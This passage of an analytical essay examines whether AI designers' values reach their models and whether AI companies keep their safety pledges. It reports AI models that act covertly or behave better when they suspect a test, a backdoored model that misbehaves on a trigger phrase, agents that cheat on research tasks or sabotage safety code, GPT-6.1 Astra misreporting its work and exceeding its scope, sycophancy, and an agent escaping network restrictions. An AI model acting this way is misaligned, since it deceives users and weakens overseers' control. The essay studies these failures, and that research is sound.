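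The numbers also depend on the company being right that it is the careful one. Two companies can each believe that their own figure is 8% and the other's is 10%, but they cannot both be right. If an outsider cannot tell them apart and puts both at 9%, abstaining gives 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1%, which is better than building even if building would displace the rival completely.

A company can displace its competitors by patenting a technology, or by winning so many customers that the others may decide to leave the market. With AI, early evidence suggests the opposite, since OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted Google to rush out its own chatbot. Some people hope that whoever first builds a very powerful AI could use it to stop everyone else. Grace (2023) objects in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can at least in theory win an ordinary arms race, but the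 winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

Displacement is almost impossible with mirror life, because one country's creation of a mirror bacterium would not prevent another country from creating one. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that the United States commit clearly to not developing it, even if it suspects that others are doing so. The paper also advises against secrecy and against statements that might start a competition, since a rival may become more likely to build when it sees others preparing to do so.

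Some philosophers think the argument fails even when its numbers are right. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought that people who simply conclude George should accept overlook his special responsibility for what he himself does and what he has built his life around. This is persuasive about George's integrity, but less so if his refusal would mean many more deaths. People who can honestly say they are in that situation deserve some sympathy.

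People who build a dangerous technology for a particular reason should at least check from time to time that the reason still holds. Nielsen observes that people now often justify the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, by saying that such weapons were inevitable, although this seems to have played little part in most participants' early thinking. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left. Hardly anyone else did. When he asked his colleagues why they were staying, they most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work.

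## Whether designers' values reach the systems they train

When a careful company builds a dangerous technology before a careless rival can, it assumes its product will reflect that care. For a language model, training must therefore produce the dispositions the designers chose. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that training would do this for a superintelligence, but researchers can try to measure whether it does for today's models. An ideal study would establish what the designers wanted before training began, how often the model behaved that way before and after training, and what else about the model changed, but few studies cover all three.

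### Models that share their makers' politics

The best-known evidence that designers' values reach their models concerns politics. Because models answer political questionnaires inconsistently, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured their political leanings indirectly in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models, from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, to describe a public figure such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this for 3,991 politicians, activists and other figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages the model supported.

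The largest differences between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese were predictable. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes than xAI's Grok was, and Alibaba's model seemed more internationally minded than Baidu's. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, who says the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but thinks they could matter once enough people rely on these models.

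### Intention, language or data

A Chinese company's model could favour Chinese leaders for at least three reasons. Somebody at the company may have wanted it to, the company may have trained it on more Chinese text, or its raters may have shared opinions that are common in China without anyone asking for them. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini and Grok differed when both answered in English. Buyl and colleagues put "creators" in their title, but they did not try to identify the causes, since most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

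Their results give mixed support to the idea that models carry what their designers intend. The German makers of a model called Teuken designed it to reflect European values, and in French and Spanish it stood out on the progressive side. However, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled xAI's, although Elon Musk founded xAI partly because he found OpenAI's models too politically correct. (Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from harsh or lenient grading.)

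Later studies disagree about the stage at which political leanings arise. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, point to the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. They classified samples of the training text behind three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the text correlated with the stances of the models at 0.88, and most of the models showed this pattern before any later training. If the 0.88 figure rests on one point per issue, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Teams that had collected their text separately ended up with very similar leanings, which suggests the leanings came from the internet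 rather than from what each team wanted.

The preferences may even belong to somebody outside the company. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that governments with control over their media already influence models through the training text. In two of their audits, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A censor's preferences can therefore reach a model without its designers noticing. Walker and Timoneda, as summarised in *We're Cooked!* (2026), similarly found that GPT models were more conservative in the languages of conservative societies.

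Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared seven models before and after post-training, the later stage of training, in which developers use examples and ratings. They asked each model which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly even-handed about China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Instructing it to be neutral weakened the preference but did not remove it. It also preferred Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, to one called Bretherland.

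Six of the seven models moved in the direction their makers' nationality would predict, with Western models moving against China and Chinese models towards it. That is suggestive, but if each model had moved at random, six or more would have fitted the pattern about 6% of the time. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French. Bladon and Bent also say they cannot tell whether the shifts were deliberate or a side effect. A company might train its model to be more helpful to its customers and accidentally change the model's answers about border disputes.

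The two accounts may be compatible, since Ceron and colleagues studied opinions on policy and Bladon and Bent studied attitudes to countries. In either case, a resemblance between a model and its makers is weak evidence about what the makers intended. Designers who wrote down what they wanted are a better starting point.

### Training from a written specification

Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is long and mostly explains the reasons for the conduct it describes, but it also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training material, including conversations in which the document is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of alternative answers. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will cope better with cases that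 no rule covers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, relies more on a ranking of instructions. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that OpenAI's most basic rules override whatever a deployer says, and a deployer's instructions generally override the user's. In a training method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, developers show a model the relevant rules and have it reason about them before it answers. They then train the model on the reasoning and answers without the rules, so that it learns to recall them. Finally, they train it further using scores from a second model that can see the rules.

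This can work very well on the behaviour it targets. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used the method to train OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding that it had broken a rule. In tests unlike those used in training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

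Compliance with a whole specification is less impressive. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against more than 100 statements of how developers wanted them to behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Violations are also more common where principles conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used more than 300,000 requests that set one legitimate value against another, such as social equity against a firm's success. On requests where 12 models disagreed strongly, OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's specification 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. The designers may be partly responsible for this, because a document that asks for two values without saying which comes first gives the model nothing definite to comply with. (These figures are for models from 2025, and newer ones may comply better.)

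### Ten faults that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a cleaner test, because they chose what to change in advance and measured it before and after. They picked ten faults, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the research. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model, checked the score, and tried again for up to 48 hours.

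Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a model that starts at 60 out of 100 and rises to 94 has gained 34 of a possible 40 points, or 85%. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving results on some tests and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents.

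For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on the hidden test, and the gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and human researchers achieved 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some faults were also harder to fix than others. In runs testing which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete set-up achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, which OpenAI had to correct in GPT-4o in 2025.

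Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test did not produce a general improvement. A designer who checks honesty in only one way may get a model that passes that check but is no more honest elsewhere. Fixing one fault can also worsen another, so in a further experiment the researchers addressed all ten faults together. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. The early version had already had some safety-related training, so the 2,400 examples were not the only reason for its score.

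Even so, this is good evidence that designers can instil a disposition when they know what they want and can test for it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that a similar agent reduced sycophancy and political bias. The blog version of Chen and colleagues' paper has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the qualifier "well-characterized" is important. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive long training on other tasks, which is what worries Pachocki.

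The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%), as far as a monitor could tell. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and a few disguised a plan that the rules forbade. Chen and colleagues wanted honest research, and they seem to have got it in nearly 98% of attempts.

### Grok and its owner

Musk wanted Grok to be a blunt alternative to politically correct chatbots. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and complained that Grok was parroting the legacy media. Grok's training had evidently not given it his view of the subject.

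xAI could change Grok faster by editing its instructions than by retraining it, and the three best-known Grok episodes of 2025 are mainly evidence about how an owner's wishes reach a finished system.

In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but it began to publish the instructions.

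On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its published instructions at the time included a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Neumann and colleagues reproduce the edits that followed, in which xAI deleted that line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. In its apology, the company blamed a separate update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. Those instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

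A new version, Grok 4, came out the day after the posts. Users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction telling it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. On 15 July xAI added an instruction not to base responses on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

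| | What somebody ordered | What nobody seems to have foreseen | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May: South Africa** | A specific answer on a political topic | Grok gave it to people who had asked about something else | Who wrote the order, and whether anyone senior approved |
| **July: antisemitic posts** | Bluntness, and replies that matched the tone of a post | Praise for Hitler | How much the model's earlier training contributed |
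| **July: searches for Musk** | Nothing, as far as the published instructions show | Grok consulted its owner's opinions | Whether training had rewarded agreement with him |

The antisemitic posts are the clearest case of distortion. Someone at xAI wanted a model that was willing to offend people and presumably took it for granted that it would not praise Hitler, but the instructions covered only the willingness to offend. The searches are harder to classify, because an owner who wanted deference would count them as a success, and outsiders can't be sure what xAI rewarded in training. The new line of 15 July suggests that the company at least did not want the public to see this behaviour.

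### How training on bad code changed a model's character

Training can produce stranger distortions than instructions do. For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

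The researchers used several controls to narrow down the cause:

- They trained a model on secure code. It gave no misaligned answers, so training on code was not enough by itself.
- They used the insecure code again, but had the user say it was for a class on computer security. The effect almost vanished.
- They trained another model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the insecure-code model had not simply lost its training to refuse.

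Researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase would have concluded that the model was fine.

The control with the class suggests that a model learns what the examples imply about the assistant's character, as well as the skill they teach. To use invented figures, suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the assistant is malicious, and each undisclosed flaw is twice as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a careless one. After ten examples, the two are about equally likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real training is messier. After 6,000 examples, this calculation would make malice nearly certain, but the model still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

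Later work supports the general idea. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that models with this problem had stronger activity in an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Suppressing the pattern made misaligned answers rarer, and training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model. That November, Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in other ways, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

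The same code had different effects depending on the purpose the examples seemed to have. A well-meaning team that gathers thousands of examples and overlooks the sloppy or dishonest ones may teach a model a character that nobody on the team has. But if a narrow set of bad examples can shift a model's character broadly, a modest number of good ones may be able to do the same, and Anthropic's constitution relies on something like this.

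### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also tended to do things users had not authorised, without checking with them first. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users about its work.

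The model had improved in another respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI wanted both, but the model became more persistent and worse at staying within scope.

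OpenAI hasn't established the cause, but an example shows how a company with the right priorities could get this result. Suppose its designers think that overstepping is twice as bad as finishing a task is good, so the training program adds 1 point when the model finishes and subtracts 2 when a grader catches it overstepping. A program can check whether the task is finished, but judging what the user would have allowed is harder, so the grader catches only 30% of cases. A model that oversteps to finish scores 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 on average, and a model that stops and asks scores 0. Training therefore favours overstepping, which the designers consider the worse outcome. The grader would have to catch more than half the cases to reverse this.

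OpenAI's own tests caught the problem, and the company cancelled a launch because of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with training that rewards the correct behaviour. In the example above, that training would work only if the graders also got better at recognising overstepping.

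### Which values transfer, and what the tests miss

Designers seem most likely to instill a disposition in a model when they can describe it briefly, judge it from the model's answers, and train and test it in several ways. Refusing plainly harmful requests meets these conditions, and avoiding claims the model has grounds to think false largely does too. Values that require weighing one good against another transfer less well, especially in long tasks. An agent that has to decide how far its permission extends needs something closer to tact, which designers have trouble describing or grading. Political leanings and general character shift easily in training, but often in ways nobody chose.

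Even a disposition that transfers well may fail too often for the way people use the model. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures daily. And if an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its limits at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

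These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, which they may not. The o3 results suggest that models can behave better when they suspect a test, and any test that did not include Betley and colleagues' hidden phrase could miss the behavior it triggers. Most tests also examine only one copy of a model at a time. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes experiments in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a company that tests one agent may learn little about how a thousand behave together. The blog also describes a method that searches for kinds of request that reliably make a model break its intended character. This should help find faults that testers would not have thought to look for, provided that someone has already specified the character.

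Handing this work to AI agents may make the remaining faults harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that sabotage nothing could produce research with errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving a company confident in a model it had failed to align. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using benchmarks to judge whether a method worked. They acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark, either because the faults are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. These faults, they add, could become dangerous in more capable models.

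## Whether good intentions survive inside AI companies

Designers can train and test for a disposition only if their company gives them the time and will hold back a product that lacks it. On 25 May 2026, at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah warned that companies are under pressure not to do this. In the speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every leading AI company, including his own, "operates inside a set of incentives and constraints" that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. (Hinton had listed only profit for the owners and curiosity for the researchers.) Olah believed that many people in the industry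 sincerely want to do right, but that these incentives will always influence them.

Founders rarely say this about their own companies, so the admission carries some weight. It also suits Anthropic, which has been pushing to brand itself as safety-oriented and ethical, according to NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI*. Olah gave no example of a decision that the incentives had changed. It seems they could change one in at least three ways: a measurable target replaces the original aim, the company speeds up to match a rival, or a funder or customer overrules the builder.

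### How an update to GPT-4o came to flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's own Model Spec explicitly discourages such behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the update, explains what went wrong.

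OpenAI trains its models on several scores, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight of each score shapes the finished model. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

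Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose training scores an honest answer 2.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 1 point. After any one change, the honest answer still scores higher, but after all three, the flattering answer leads by half a point.

When OpenAI tested the combined model, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

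So OpenAI trusted the good numbers over a few people's unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was a poor check for this fault because training had just rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial measured whether users were pleased. The testers' impressions were OpenAI's only independent measurement, but OpenAI favored the trial results over them because the impressions were not numerical.

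It is harder to say whether commercial pressure played a part. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention revenue or a deadline, or say who made the decision. Users who like a product tend to keep using it, so the target also served the company's financial interest, and the launch could go ahead without anyone being greedy. The quick withdrawal also depended on the fault being obvious. If the update had made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over a year, four days of use would probably not have revealed it.

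OpenAI promised afterwards that faults such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even if the evidence for them was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the kind of decision it had promised to make. This is some evidence that the lesson lasted, though by then the company had other reasons to be careful.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

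Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic said more directly that if one of its models needed stronger security, it would pause training any equally capable model until that security was ready.

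Under a footnote to the same document, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version had allowed such a reduction only in an "extreme emergency".

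Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps existing safeguards but promises to delay only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The difference looks roughly like this:

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
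|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| **All close rivals have strong protections** | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| **A close rival has weak protections** | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | No promise to delay |

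The promise is missing in the last row, where a company would find it hardest to keep.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused and others did not, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Later models would also need some safeguards that no single company could put in place, and governments had moved slowly.

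Williams and Freund mention another reason, which bears on Olah's point. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. If this is right, a strict promise can make the people who made it less honest about whether its conditions have been met.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the change "quite the gut punch". He thought Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in restricting itself, though he accepted that it had technically reserved the right to do so. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and that a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not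 get the same reaction. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some might treat the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. And if the real problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund eventually accepted Anthropic's change to its pledge, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would break. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal to the sceptics, because it means the original pledge was never as reliable as many people believed. They add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

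The argument about rivals also depends on figures that Anthropic did not supply. As the earlier example of a careful and a careless company showed, going ahead is safer than abstaining only if it displaces a more dangerous system or makes that system much safer. Anthropic changed its policy because of its rivals' speed, but acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

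According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be badly designed, as this one may have been, but it returns the decision to people who, by Olah's account, are influenced by the incentives they face at the time.

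### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

On the day the new policy took effect, the US military, an Anthropic customer, wanted Amodei to drop a different restriction. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first AI company to put a leading model on the US government's classified networks, and in 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to rule out two military uses of Claude. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, it did not think today's models "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and it considered mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights.

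Anthropic had not refused to take part in war. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

That same month Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), directed his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the next steps from a court's later opinion:

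- On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The risk label went further than cancelling a contract would have, because it also let the government bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

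The government argued that it could not depend on a tool whose maker might object to how soldiers used it. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and that much of the department's supply chain consists of companies that develop weapons. His list is broader than the two exceptions Anthropic described. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people might die if a model refused in the middle of a mission. The government's position also has a democratic argument in its favor, since voters can remove a president but not a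 software supplier.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and using a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. It also warned that any American company could now suffer for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The government's case looks strongest as a reason not to buy Claude. A department that wants a tool without those limits can go to another supplier. The case less clearly justifies labelling the company a danger to national security, particularly as, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited.

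The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, citing "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the second law doesn't require the supplier to mean any harm. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain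 Risk*).

Anthropic kept its limits, so in that sense the customer did not overrule the builder. But by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI in classified systems, so Anthropic's limits may now restrain very little of what the military does.

The refusal is still evidence against the view that incentives decide everything. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Harris and Cho also report a surge in public use of Claude, but the company could not have been sure of that when it refused. In the same week, it loosened a promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors, but kept a restriction even though it lost a very powerful customer by doing so. Perhaps its leaders cared more about the restriction, or perhaps they thought the company could survive losing a customer but could not survive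 losing its lead.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to limit funders' influence through the company's legal form. They founded it as a nonprofit in 2015 so that nobody would own it. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

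In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not keep the staff or the funding from going elsewhere. Many of the designers took Altman's side, some out of loyalty or distrust of the board, and some perhaps because they were about to sell shares at a high price.

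In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would have kept a stake but lost control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The revised restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the caps on investors' profits and made the business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

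The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can also halt a release.

On paper, the nonprofit kept control. But it used to have a claim on everything above the caps, and now its wealth rises and falls with the share price, like any other shareholder's. At the outset, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so if the nonprofit ever has to overrule the company, most of its directors will be overruling a decision they helped make.

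### The companies that held back in 2026

Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped the later training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got round network restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

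Staff called for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

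The timing suggests that incidents prompted the pauses. OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, its second came days after the escape of 20 September, and Anthropic's came after it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. People at both companies had worried about such incidents for years without getting a pause.

A company with a conscience and a company afraid of being sued would both stop training after their agents had broken into somebody else's computers, so stopping doesn't show which motive a company had. Better evidence would be a company holding back over a fault that had hurt no outsider and that outsiders might never have discovered. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since OpenAI found the fault in its own tests. But the company was already under scrutiny, and those test results would have looked very bad in court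 if it had released the model and the model had then overstepped, so both motives were probably present.

The pauses also required fairly little sacrifice. The ones with a known length lasted weeks, and the two companies held back at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other, as one would expect if a rival's speed matters a great deal. Anthropic's pause came six months after it had dropped its pledge, which suggests that a company doesn't need a binding promise to stop briefly. Nobody has yet seen whether either company would stop for a year while a competitor carried on.

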